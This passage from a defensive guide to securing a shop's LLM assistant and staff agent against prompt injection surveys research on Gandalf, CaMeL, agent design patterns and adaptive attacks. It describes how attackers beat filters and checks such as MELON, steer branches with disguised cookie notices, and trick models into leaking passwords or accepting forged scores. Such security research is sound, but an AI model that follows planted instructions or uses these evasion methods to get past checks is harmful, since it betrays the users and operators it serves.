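The developer chooses λ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much honest customers' convenience counts compared with stopping attackers.

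Suppose the shop has to choose between two defences for its assistant. Defence A has a Q of 0.90 and an R of 0.99, and defence B has a Q of 0.97 and an R of 0.90. They are equally good when:

0.90 + 0.09λ = 0.97 − 0.07λ, which gives λ = 0.07 ÷ 0.16 ≈ 0.44

The shop should choose B below 0.44 and A above it. The next table uses the 100 refund attempts a month from the shop's ranking of threats and counts the other 19,900 conversations as honest.

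| | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers who succeed each month | 10 | 3 |
| Honest customers refused each month | 199 | 1,990 |
| V if λ = 0.25 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| V if λ = 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.92 |

Defence A is clearly better for the chat window, although the scores look close. Defence B stops seven more attackers but refuses 1,791 more honest customers. If each of those seven attackers would have taken £50, B saves £350, or about 20p for each extra customer it refuses. A refused customer may phone the shop or buy a sofa elsewhere, and either costs the shop far more than 20p. If a refusal costs the shop £1, λ in the formula is about 0.80.

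The enquiry form is different because a false alarm there only means that an employee, rather than the agent, reads the form. Suppose the shop gets 300 forms a month and reading one costs £2 in staff time. Defence B sends 27 more forms a month to staff than A does, which costs £648 a year. If the defences reduce the expected £12,000 yearly loss from data theft in proportion to Q, £1,200 remains with A and £360 with B. B therefore saves £840 a year compared with A, slightly more than the added staff cost. The same shop can want a strict filter on the form and a lenient one elsewhere.

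### The Gandalf experiment

Pfister and colleagues applied these measures to Gandalf, a game that their company, Lakera, has run online since May 2023. Players try to make a chatbot reveal a password, then enter it to move to the next level, so the game records every success without anyone having to judge the chatbot's answers.

For a little over five weeks in October and November 2024, the researchers ran a version that randomly assigned each player to one of three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini or GPT-4) and one of three tasks: a general assistant, a program that summarised whatever the player submitted, or a chatbot that talked only about wizards. Players first beat a chatbot with no defence and then one with a single sentence forbidding it to reveal the password. They then faced three stronger defences in random order, and finally all three combined. The researchers collected 279,675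 prompts from 15,448 players.

To measure the effect on honest users, they sent the general assistant 1,000 ordinary prompts and 60 borderline ones, which were harmless but likely to trigger a defence, such as a request to spell a word backwards. These are the results for GPT-4:

| Defence | Attackers who failed (Q) | Ordinary prompts refused | Borderline prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence rule | 20% | 0.3% | 1.8% |
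| The rule and a search for forbidden words | 43% | 3.4% | 26.3% |
| The rule and a second model as checker | 39% | 0.5% | 3.5% |
| Long, detailed system prompt | 93% | 0.2% | 3.5% |
| Word search, checker and long prompt combined | Not comparable | 1.9% | 26.3% |

The last row has no comparable Q because only players who had beaten the other three defences reached that level. Among them, 2.9% beat the combined defence in the general task, 6.3% in summarising and 6.4% in the wizard task. That is at most 1% of everyone who played.

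The combination worked because the defences caught different attacks. The researchers took the last prompt from each session against the three stronger defences, left out those that the one-sentence rule stopped, and sent the rest to all three. Only 14.5% triggered every defence. Blocking a prompt when any defence flagged it gave a Q of 0.87, but an R of only 0.62 on the borderline prompts. Blocking only when all three flagged it gave a Q of 0.15 and an R of 0.99. For a developer with a λ of 0.75, an intermediate rule scored 0.85, compared with 0.68 for the strict rule and 0.78 for the lenient one.

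The figures are a poor guide to what an attacker would achieve today. Providers have since replaced all three models, and Guo and colleagues found that GPT-5-Mini resisted 99% of a collection of older Gandalf prompts even before they gave it extra training. But replaying old prompts is an easy test, and their paid attackers still beat that model on more than a third of tasks. The game also tests only whether a model reveals a password, which has a clear yes-or-no outcome. It doesn't cover attacks that exploit something an assistant is allowed to do, such as a customer talking it into a refund.

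Lakera sells defences of this kind, so it has an interest in concluding that several layers are better than one. It has published the data, so others can check the analysis. The researchers warn against reading the table as a ranking, because they put more work into the long prompt than into the checker. Their players were not criminals, and the game gave them hints about the defence they faced, whereas real attackers would have to discover this themselves.

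### Why a strong prompt changes answers it never blocks

Judging by refusals alone, the long system prompt looks almost free, but a refusal count misses part of the cost.

A filter affects only the messages it blocks, but a system prompt is part of the text from which the model predicts every answer. Several paragraphs about suspicious users and forbidden hints can therefore change the reply to someone who asks for a recipe. Pfister and colleagues compared GPT-4's answers to harmless prompts with and without the defences. With the one-sentence rule, the median answer was 98% as long as without any defence. With the long prompt, it was 85% as long, and the content also changed more.

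Sometimes the secret turned up in unrelated answers. One password was "impeccable", and when someone asked about a band's concerts, the chatbot praised the musicians' impeccable skill. Under the long prompt, the password appeared as an ordinary word in about 5% of GPT-4's answers to harmless prompts. Some of these cases must be coincidence, since the model might have used the word anyway, but they are what one would expect if the whole system prompt influences each answer.

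Shorter answers aren't always worse, and a furniture shop may prefer them. The programmers can compare the short and long prompts by sending the assistant 100 old customer questions with each, then asking a colleague to pick the more helpful answer in each pair without knowing which prompt produced it.

### Narrowing the task

Gandalf players had more trouble beating the narrower chatbots. Against GPT-4, they solved an average of 1.73 levels in the general task, 1.37 in the wizard task and 1.28 in the summarising task. The general task was also the easiest with the other two models. More attacks stand out when a chatbot has a narrow job. For example, disguising a request with odd spelling or a code was much less effective against the wizard chatbot, probably because the model did not recognise the disguised text as being about wizards.

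The exception matters for the shop's staff-side agent, which summarises enquiries. Prompts telling the model to disregard its instructions succeeded about half the time in the summarising task and a fifth of the time in the general one, after the researchers adjusted for differences in models and levels.

Telling a model to stay on topic is not enough. *OffTopicEval* (2025) tested how well models with a specific job refuse requests outside it, and found that even the strongest were far from reliable. Short additions to the prompt that direct the model back to its instructions or to the user's question improved refusals substantially. Another option is a separate gate that rejects or redirects off-topic requests. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) builds one from the model's internal activations, which a shop with a rented model can't see. According to the paper, such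 gates may wrongly reject some groups of users more often than others, so the shop should check this for customers who write in other languages.

A developer can also train a small model to do only one task. In JATMO, a method from 2024, the developer takes a model that has never learned to follow instructions and trains it on examples of that task. Suri and McCrae (2025), in *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks*, used JATMO to make models that summarise product reviews, which is close to what the shop needs. Their automated attacks tried to make the models add a particular word or reveal the date. The attacks succeeded 10 to 25% of the time against three such models and every time against GPT-3.5, which the researchers had trained on the same reviews.

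Among the three small models, the one that wrote the best summaries was also the easiest to hijack, and GPT-3.5 scored far higher than any of them on summaries. Suri and McCrae conclude that quality and vulnerability rise together. Four models of different sizes are weak evidence for that, and GPT-3.5 had an unfair advantage because it wrote the reference summaries that the others were scored against. A shop could still use a model like this to write short summaries of reviews and give the assistant those summaries in place of the reviews, but a hijacked summary could carry a false claim into the conversation.

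### Blocking the session

Attackers rarely succeed on the first try. In Gandalf, successful players needed an average of 34 prompts to beat GPT-4 when it was set up as a general assistant with the long prompt. Many failed attempts trigger a defence, but a system that judges each message separately doesn't take those earlier attempts into account.

Pfister and colleagues examined the sessions in which the winning prompt got past all three defences. If the combined defence had ended each session after three blocked prompts, it would have stopped 75% of these attacks, because in those cases it had already blocked three prompts before the winning one. The players didn't know about such a rule, though, and an attacker who did could send fewer clumsy prompts or start again under a new name.

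The harm to honest customers depends on whether false alarms are independent. Suppose 20,000 customers a month each send four messages, and the filter wrongly flags 2% of honest messages, about the rate for the combined defence with GPT-4. If false alarms are independent, about 1,550 customers would have at least one message blocked. The chance that a given customer has three or more blocked is about 0.003%, or less than one customer a month. The researchers also assumed independence. But a customer whose wording triggers the filter will probably ask again in similar words. For customers who write like the borderline prompts, 26% of which were flagged, the chance of three or more blocked messages rises to about 6%.

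The shop's assistant should therefore pass the conversation to an employee after three flags, instead of cutting the customer off. The programmers should count flags by customer account, since a count tied to the chat window resets when the customer opens a new one. This works well for refunds, which require a login, but less well for anonymous visitors.

Enquiry forms have no session, but the programmers can count flags across all forms. If the filter flags too many forms in one day, the software can pause the staff-side agent and have employees read the forms themselves. With 300 forms a month and defence B, honest customers cause about one false alarm a day. Pausing the agent at three flags a day would then interrupt it needlessly two or three times a month, and pausing it at five would do so about once in nine months.

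## Limiting what a deceived application can do

Somebody will eventually trick one of the shop's applications, even if it has strict instructions, a well-trained model and a filter. David C advises developers to design for that outcome. He says the worst case of a successful prompt attack is whatever the attacker could do with direct access to the application's tools.

His December 2025 post for the National Cyber Security Centre recommends concentrating on *deterministic* safeguards, meaning ordinary code that applies the same rule however persuasive a message is. He also endorses a rule, from a discussion on X between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of any party whose text it processes. He advises developers to log tool calls and investigate failed ones, because attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works. He adds that a system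 that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use of a language model.

The staff-side agent breaks the rule on privileges whenever it opens an enquiry form, because it reads a stranger's text while it has access to every customer record.

### Least privilege for each tool

The programmers should start by deleting unnecessary tools, since nobody can misuse a tool that the application doesn't have. Then they can limit what the remaining tools do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of replacing a standard command for finding files, which can also run programs on the files it finds, with a purpose-built search tool. Similarly, the shop can replace a general database query with a function that returns the status, contents and delivery date of one order.

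Limiting what an assistant can do takes some programming time and rules out some requests that it could have handled. The limits fail when developers judge each tool separately. Even an agent that seems harmless because it can only search for files and move them could be tricked by planted text into finding confidential files and moving them to a public network drive.

### Permissions from the logged-in user

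The order lookup should take the customer's identity from the website's login and give the model no field for entering a different one. The model then can't fetch another customer's order, whatever it has read. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues treat the user's access rights as the upper limit on an agent's access and recommend restricting the agent further where possible.

Customers now have to log in before the assistant can discuss an order, and some will phone instead. Planted text can also still misuse the user's own rights. For example, a hotel's description could get a booking assistant to reserve the most expensive suite, even if the assistant can do only what its user can. People who have lost access to their accounts can't log in, which is why the Instagram thieves chose account recovery. The shop should leave recovery to a conventional process without a model.

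### Limits in ordinary code

The model may call the refund function, but the function's own checks should determine whether a refund is paid. The model supplies only an item from the order and a reason from a fixed list. The function checks that the order belongs to the customer, that the item has arrived and that it hasn't already been refunded. It then calculates the refund from the item's price, up to £50.

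The function can also count. Suppose honest customers receive about five refunds a day, and the programmers allow one automatic refund per customer every 90 days and 12 a day across the shop. The most the assistant can pay out is:

12 × £50 = £600 a day

Without supervision, that would still come to £219,000 a year, so somebody has to read the list of refunds. If an employee does this every weekday morning, the longest gap between checks is from Friday morning to Monday morning. This gap covers parts of four calendar days, so an attacker could take at most £2,400 before anyone looked.

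On a day with many genuine claims, the thirteenth customer has to wait for an employee, and a fraudster could use up the allowance out of spite. The code also cannot check whether a shelf is cracked, so a customer who lies convincingly can still get up to £50. Programming mistakes are another risk. If two requests for the same refund arrive at the same moment, both may pass the check before the software has recorded either. The database should therefore check and record a refund in one indivisible step.

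Requests that the code refuses are useful warning signs. A model will sometimes get an order number wrong, but a customer whose conversation produces five requests for other people's orders is worth investigating.

### Allow-lists for outgoing addresses

An *allow-list* contains the only addresses an application may contact or show. Salesforce's experience showed that somebody has to maintain the list, because useful links break when their addresses are missing and because an approved domain can change hands.

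A check can fail even if the list of approved sites is right, because the checking code and the browser may read the same address differently. If the code only tests whether an address begins with the shop's domain name, an address that leads somewhere else can pass, because a browser treats any text before an @ sign as a username and connects to whatever comes after it. A redirect on an approved site can also send the browser to a site that the code never checked.

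The programmers can split the address with a standard library, compare the complete host name with the list of allowed hosts, reject any address that contains a username, and build a new address from the checked parts. It is safer still if the model never writes addresses and instead returns a product number, so that the shop's code can add the matching link and photo. The shop should apply the same list to connections its own server makes, including name lookups, which SalesBleed used to get data out.

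### Confirmation by a person

A person can catch things that code can't, such as a photo of a different bookcase. If 200 refund requests a month exceed £50 and each takes an employee six minutes, reviewing them takes 20 hours a month.

People may approve an application's requests without reading them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues cite research showing that people who find notices annoying stop reading them, and that laypeople often rely too much on a computer's suggestions. Even careful people can check only what the screen shows, and a hijacked email assistant could hide confidential data in a draft using characters that don't display. Exempting messages to colleagues from approval would save time, but an attacker could use such a message to ask a colleague to approve something dangerous.

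Text in an enquiry form can make the agent's summary misleading, so the shop's approval page for large refunds should show the order, the price, earlier refunds and the customer's photo, with no text from the model. The shop should also keep the number of approval requests small enough that employees have time to read each one.

### Sandboxing

A sandbox limits the damage when an application runs code that a model wrote or opens a file from a stranger. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues judge that a data analysis agent loses no usefulness in a sandbox. But a sandbox doesn't stop an agent from misusing a permitted tool. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, a critique of a research system for securing agents, point out that if a sandbox allows email, a hijacked agent can still send confidential data in a plausible message. Sandboxes can also have security flaws, as Copilot's did.

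Neither of the shop's applications runs code written by a model, so the programmers need a sandbox only for opening customers' photos. A malformed image can exploit a flaw in the software that reads it.

### Six designs that separate decisions from untrusted text

Besides restricting individual actions, a developer can design the application so that untrusted text never reaches the model that chooses the actions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They doubt that general-purpose agents can meet this requirement with current models, so they propose six designs for more limited agents.

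| Design | How it works | What an attack can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns a request into one of a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Choose the wrong action from the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model lists its tool calls before it reads any outside text | Change what goes into those calls, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no, which code can combine with the others | Falsify the answer about its own document |
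| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools. Another reads outside text, has no tools, and returns results that the first handles only by name | Falsify a result |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and passes outside text to a model without tools | Falsify a value that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's message before the model writes its answer | Influence the search that came before the removal |

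"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" includes a support chatbot for a furniture retailer among its ten worked examples. The paper recommends an action selector that accepts only requests similar to those on a prepared list, though this wrongly blocks legitimate requests the developers didn't anticipate. If a model has to tidy up the result, the software first removes the customer's message. The paper also considers a separate classifier that rejects off-topic questions, but a customer can get past it by combining a furniture question with an unrelated one in the same message.

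That example assumes the chatbot doesn't read product reviews, but the shop assistant does. Another example, a product recommender, processes reviews with map-reduce. A model reads each review separately and fills in fixed categories, such as whether the product is easy to use, and the software then combines the results. A planted review can therefore have no more effect than a very flattering one.

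### How CaMeL works

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, the most developed version of "code, then execute". CaMeL addresses a weakness in the dual LLM design, which Willison proposed in 2023. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's email address is in some meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can replace the address with their own. In the dual LLM design, the planning model never reads the notes, so its plan is correct, but the document still goes to the attacker.

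Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the system with a similar request, to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about a meeting:

1. The planning model sees the request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the programming language Python.
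2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it without showing it to the planning model.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and must return something in the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it. These labels are called *capabilities*. The address came from the email, so it gets the email's untrusted label.
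5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks a policy that the developer or user has written. If the policy requires a trusted recipient and the address isn't on the user's list, the interpreter asks the user or refuses.

The fifth step would catch the false address in the meeting notes. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that people have to write and maintain these policies, and that users may tire of approving exceptions. Willison adds that even careful people make mistakes, citing the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged.

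### Attacks stopped and tasks completed

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a collection of 97 simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with planted attacks. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all of the attacks and completed tasks at a rate comparable to an undefended agent's. Tallam and Miller quote a 67% completion rate from an early version of the CaMeL work.

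Later tests also found that CaMeL stops nearly all attacks, but they measured a larger drop in completed tasks than earlier tests had. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) split the AgentDojo tools among several cooperating agents and ran 949 attacked tasks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro accounted for nearly all the successes without CaMeL. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, though the researchers caution that stronger attacks might have.

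On a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Most failures happened because CaMeL has to follow the program it wrote beforehand, so it can't add a step when a lookup turns up something unexpected, as an ordinary agent can.

Those tests left out the policies in step 5, which reduce task completion more. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran the 16 banking tasks three times each. With its policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed only 18 of 48 runs, about half as many as with them off. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, ran all 97 tasks without attacks, using the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. CaMeL completed 49, and many of the others failed because the model's program didn't do what the user had asked.

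An attacker can rephrase a message until a filter passes it, but no phrasing can add a step to CaMeL's program. On new attack cases in *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time without a defence, 7.5% with a filter that used a model to screen outside text, and 2.5% with CaMeL. The filter completed 90% of the tasks, while CaMeL completed only 27.5%. Every rate is a multiple of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 cases, so the gap in security between the two defences may amount to two attacks.

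CaMeL is also slow. *ToolFence* (2026) attributes this to the planning model writing long programs and rewriting them after errors, and to the extra model calls for untrusted text. Customers in a chat would notice the delay more than an employee whose summaries arrive overnight.

### What the separation guarantees

Peters-Gill and colleagues call the central guarantee *control-flow integrity*, meaning that the application's tool calls and their order stay within a program that depends only on the user's request and other trusted text. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* examines the two-model design with computer-checked proofs. Planted text cannot add a tool call to the plan; it can only cause a wrong answer, which the plan then uses.

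An attack can still do considerable harm within those limits. If a user asks for a summary of a supplier's emails, one of the emails can make the summary false. The tools work as intended and no policy applies, so the user believes the false summary.

Planted text can also influence which of the program's existing branches runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this *branch steering*. The paper adapts CaMeL to agents that click on a screen, whose programs have to allow for events such as a cookie notice. An advertisement disguised as a cookie notice could then get the agent to click through to the attacker's site. Policies were little help, because a click has no fixed meaning that a rule could check. At best, the adapted system kept 57% of the performance of leading models.

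The guarantee is also weak when the user's request lets outside data decide what the application does. Garby and colleagues found two attacks that succeeded when CaMeL ran without policies and the user had asked it to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model had written a program that could call any tool, and the file's contents determined which ones it called.

For the furniture shop, CaMeL's most important limit is that it treats the user's request as trusted. It protects an employee from a malicious email, but it doesn't protect the shop from a customer who asks for an undeserved refund, because that customer is the user.

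### Leaks in the tracking, and CaMeL's successors

Garby and colleagues also found that CaMeL's labels can miss information. Suppose a program sets a flag to "yes" and changes it to "no" if an account balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips the change, so CaMeL never labels the flag as secret, even though it now reveals something about the balance. The interpreter also runs inside an ordinary loop that retries failed programs. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal all of it. These leaks are hard to exploit because an outsider can't write the program, but they matter to a company that relies on CaMeL as a guarantee.

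The same paper presents LLMbda, a system that tracks labels in a small programming language and has computer-checked proofs that the tracking has no such gaps. An agent built with it completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL with policies on, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both successful attacks, the user had asked the agent to pay whatever a text file said, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Tracking where data came from could not prevent this, because the user had told the agent to trust that file.

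Peters-Gill and colleagues found another gap when one CaMeL agent gives work to another. In their example, a user asked for a summary of job applicants' details to be sent to a colleague on Slack. Planted text in the applicant database ended up in the summary, which the first agent included in its instructions to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated those instructions as trusted and also emailed the details to an outside address. The researchers closed the gap by sending instructions and data between agents separately, after which none of the attacks succeeded. The fix lowered the completion rate on the maintenance tasks by another 3.2 points on average.

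CaMeLoT, from Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole program before any of it runs. It can enforce rules about order, such as requiring approval before an agent disconnects a computer, and it returns a faulty program to the model for repair. In one test it caught all seven unsafe plans, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose rules that CaMeL cannot express, so the result shows what CaMeLoT adds but not how often that matters.

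### The furniture shop's applications, redesigned

CaMeL needs a model to write its program because an office assistant may receive any request. The shop's applications do the same few jobs every day, so the programmers can write the programs themselves. This provides the same separation and avoids a model's planning mistakes.

In the new staff-side agent, ordinary code receives the enquiry form and sends only its text to a model with no access to tools or customer records. The model chooses an enquiry type from a list and writes a summary of up to 300 characters. The staff page shows the summary as plain text beside the customer's record, which comes directly from the database. Employees no longer get a single summary combining the enquiry and the record, so they have to read the record themselves. They should reply only to the address in the record, because anyone can type somebody else's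 name into a form.

When a customer posts a review, a separate model call now reads it in place of the shop assistant and rates the product from 1 to 5 for comfort, sturdiness and ease of assembly. Code then averages the ratings. If 40 reviews give a chair 3.5 for comfort and a planted one gives it 5, the average rises only to 3.54. A seller could still post 100 fake reviews, but shops faced that problem long before they had chatbots. The drawback is that the assistant can no longer tell customers about details the ratings don't cover, such as a chair that squeaks after a month.

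The assistant's order lookup and refund function work as described above. The chat window shows plain text, and the code adds links and photos. For questions about returns, the code can display the relevant passage of the shop's policy instead of the model's paraphrase. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest something similar for a chatbot that answers questions about medicines, but note that a manipulative user could still make the search leave out a relevant passage.

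If the assistant passes a large refund request to the staff-side agent, it should send the customer's words as text to summarise, never as part of the agent's instructions. Otherwise the shop would recreate the gap that Peters-Gill and colleagues found.

### The threat table after the redesign

The table uses the shop's earlier estimates, including the one for the image route that the two quick tests revealed.

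| Threat | Expected yearly loss before | After the redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Enquiry form leads to theft of customer records | £12,000 | Gone: the model that reads the form has no records |
| Customer talks the assistant into an undeserved refund | £3,000 | Remains, with a maximum of £600 a day |
| Planted review sends out customers' addresses through an image | £2,000 | Gone: reviews stay out of the chat, and code adds all images |
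| Planted review triggers refunds | £1,500 | Gone: reviews stay out of the chat |
| Delivery note leads to theft of customer records | £1,200 | Gone: the staff-side model no longer reads delivery notes |
| Embarrassing screenshot | £800 | Remains |

The four closed routes account for £16,700 of the £20,500 expected loss. They stay closed only while the code does what the programmers intended. A new feature can reopen one, for example if somebody gives the staff-side model access to customer records to improve its summaries.

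The limit of one automatic refund every 90 days should also reduce the £3,000, by an amount that depends on how many of the 60 yearly frauds come from repeat customers. The shop could instead send every refund request to an employee. At £2 of staff time each, handling 150 honest and 100 dishonest requests a month would cost £6,000 a year, and employees would still believe some of the lies.

Some harms that were never given a figure also remain. The assistant could promise a refund that the code will not pay, or misstate a delivery date. Nothing happens in the shop's systems, but an honest customer might rely on the answer, as Jake Moffatt relied on one from Air Canada's chatbot. An enquiry form can still produce a false summary, such as one saying that a manager promised a £400 refund. If managers have to enter their promises in the shop's records, the employee will find no such promise there.

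## Testing against attackers who adapt

The redesign should close four of the shop's six routes. The programmers still need to know whether their code does what they intended, and how often a stubborn customer can talk the assistant into a refund that the policy excludes. They can find out by attacking copies of both applications that contain invented customers and a refund tool that issues no real refunds.

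Testers often measure a defence by sending it a fixed list of known attacks and counting how many work. A real attacker can read a refusal, revise the attack and try again. Researchers call this an *adaptive attack*, and it often beats defences that stop everything on the list.

### Choosing an event that software can check

A test needs a definition of success that software can check, such as one based on refund records. "The customer manipulated the assistant" is too vague because it depends on someone's impression of the conversation.

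| What the attacker wants | Event that counts as success |
|---|---|
| An undeserved refund | A refund entry for an order that the policy excludes |
| Another customer's details | The email address of an invented customer, used nowhere else, appears in an answer, a tool call or an outgoing request |
| Free programming | Program code in an answer |
| A false statement of the returns policy | An employee reads the answer and finds that it contradicts the policy |

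A precise check can measure the wrong thing. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) has 21 test scenarios, each with an automatic check. In one, a model drafts replies to support tickets, and the attacker wins if a certain referral code appears in any draft. The check also counts drafts addressed to the attacker, so the attacker can win without the code reaching another customer. The definition of success also affects the totals. In 945 contests, the main checks counted 108 successes, or 11%. A broader check, which searched everything the models wrote for protected text, counted 152, or 16%.

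### Building the two sets of conversations

The best source of attacks is the shop's own records of refund claims that turned out to be false, conversations the filter flagged, and requests the refund function refused. The programmers can turn each case into a short brief for an attacker, either a person or another model. For example, a brief might describe a customer who bought a chair five months ago, no longer likes the colour and wants £45 back, although the return deadline has passed.

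The briefs should include plausible stories as well as crude commands. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, deceiving someone by ordinary persuasion. But the briefs should not let the attacker claim in the first message that the chair arrived broken. Neither a model nor an employee can detect that lie from the chat, so allowing it would only measure how many attackers thought of it.

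The second set measures usefulness. The programmers can take 300 old conversations with honest customers, replace the names and note the correct outcome of each. About 50 of the 300 should look suspicious, such as one in which a customer makes a genuine claim for a second damaged item in a month.

The programmers should keep half of each set aside until they have finished adjusting the prompt and filters. Otherwise the assistant may handle only the cases they have already seen.

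### Letting the attacker see the answers

The contests run by Jain and colleagues show how much it matters that an attacker can try again. An attacking model received a goal, wrote a message, read the reply and the result of the check, and tried again, up to 15 times. The defending model had no memory of earlier rounds, just as the shop assistant has none of earlier conversations. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles.

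| Rounds allowed | Contests in which the attacker had succeeded |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3.7% |
| 5 | 5.1% |
| 10 | 9.0% |
| 15 | 11.4% |

Attacks on each defender succeeded 0 to 1% of the time in the first round. After 15 rounds, the success rate was 7.9% against Claude, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini. These figures come from the full paper; the abstract that Jain and colleagues published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 gives a range of 8.3 to 19.0%. The rate was still rising at round 15, so a longer test would have found more failures.

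In a separate experiment on three scenarios, Jain and colleagues gave some attackers 15 tries without showing them their earlier attempts or the replies. These attackers won none of 36 contests, while attackers who could see the replies won 13 of 36. Two of those 13 may be scoring errors, but the difference remains large without them. More tries helped mainly because attackers could learn from the earlier ones.

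The safest model also depended on the scenario. In one scenario, the defender was a coding assistant with a previous user's password in its context. In 60 further contests per model, Claude revealed the password 30 times, GPT-5.4 six times and Gemini three times, so a developer who chose Claude for its low average would have picked the worst of the three at keeping that password secret. In another scenario, an attacker whose academic paper had been rejected sent forged review scores. Gemini accepted the paper in 26 of 60 contests, GPT-5.4 in one and Claude in none.

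Defences were just as uneven. A paragraph telling the model to distrust later additions that contradict the original material cut successful attacks using forged scores from 13 in 45 to none, but the password leaked 18 times in 45 with or without that paragraph.

### Twelve defences under attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025; published at USENIX Security 2026) tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks. The original papers for most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

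| Type of defence | Defences | Success of the automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra text in the prompt | Spotlighting, sandwiching, RPO | 95% or more |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96 to 100% |
| Filters | Protect AI's classifier, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 90 to 94%, except 71% for PIGuard |
| Secret checks | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel beaten in every case; MELON 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew how it worked |

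The results for spotlighting, sandwiching and the filters come from tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro. MELON, one of the secret checks, runs the agent a second time with only a request to summarise what its tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, MELON treats them as caused by planted text. An attacker who knew this could plant text telling the agent not to make the attacker's tool calls when summarising.

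All the attacks repeat the same cycle: propose some texts, score them, keep the best and use them to write better ones. Nasr and colleagues used four versions:

- *Gradient* attacks use the model's internal calculations to decide which words to change, so they need access to the model itself.
- *Reinforcement learning* trains an attacking model by rewarding it for texts that work.
- *Search* has one model write eight new texts at a time and another rate the results from 1 to 10, for up to 800 tries.
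- *Human attackers* read the agent's response and rewrite their text by hand.

Many of the winning texts looked like office procedures and presented the attacker's task as a step needed to complete the user's request. A filter that blocked such text would also block many legitimate business messages.

The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand because automatic scoring can mislead. In one test, the attacking model raised its score by repeating a phrase many times, which showed nothing about the defence. The shop's programmers should likewise read every conversation that their software counts as a successful attack.

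The study also measured usefulness on AgentDojo, the collection of simulated office tasks that researchers used to test CaMeL. These are the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the search | Median tries before a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
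| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

The median covers only the cases in which the search succeeded. A test with only the fixed attack would have rated MELON, PIGuard and undefended GPT-5 Mini as perfect, although the search succeeded against that model 75% of the time. GPT-5 Mini resisted better than Gemini, and spotlighting lowered the search's success rate against it to 47%. Nasr and colleagues expect repeated searches to raise that rate.

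The human version was a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote text for an agent to read, watched its reasoning and tool calls, and tried again. There were 40 challenges, and at least one person beat each of them. In the 29 cases that both people and the search attempted, people succeeded in all of them and the search in 69%. That comparison favours the people, because hundreds of them competed against a single run of the search. Three people tried all 29 cases. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two.

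An earlier study, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025), found the same weakness in eight defences against planted instructions. The researchers tuned an attack to each defence and succeeded more than half the time against every one. A trained classifier that had caught 61% of the original attacks caught between 1 and 10% of the tuned ones. The two agents ran on small models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, and the attacker had full access to the models and defences, which an attacker would not have with a rented model. The researchers did not measure how the defences affected ordinary tasks.

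Attacks that Zhan and colleagues tuned to one defence usually worked less well against the others. This suggests that combining several defences might give better protection, but they did not test that. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still succeeded against several filters combined.

### What a breakable defence is worth

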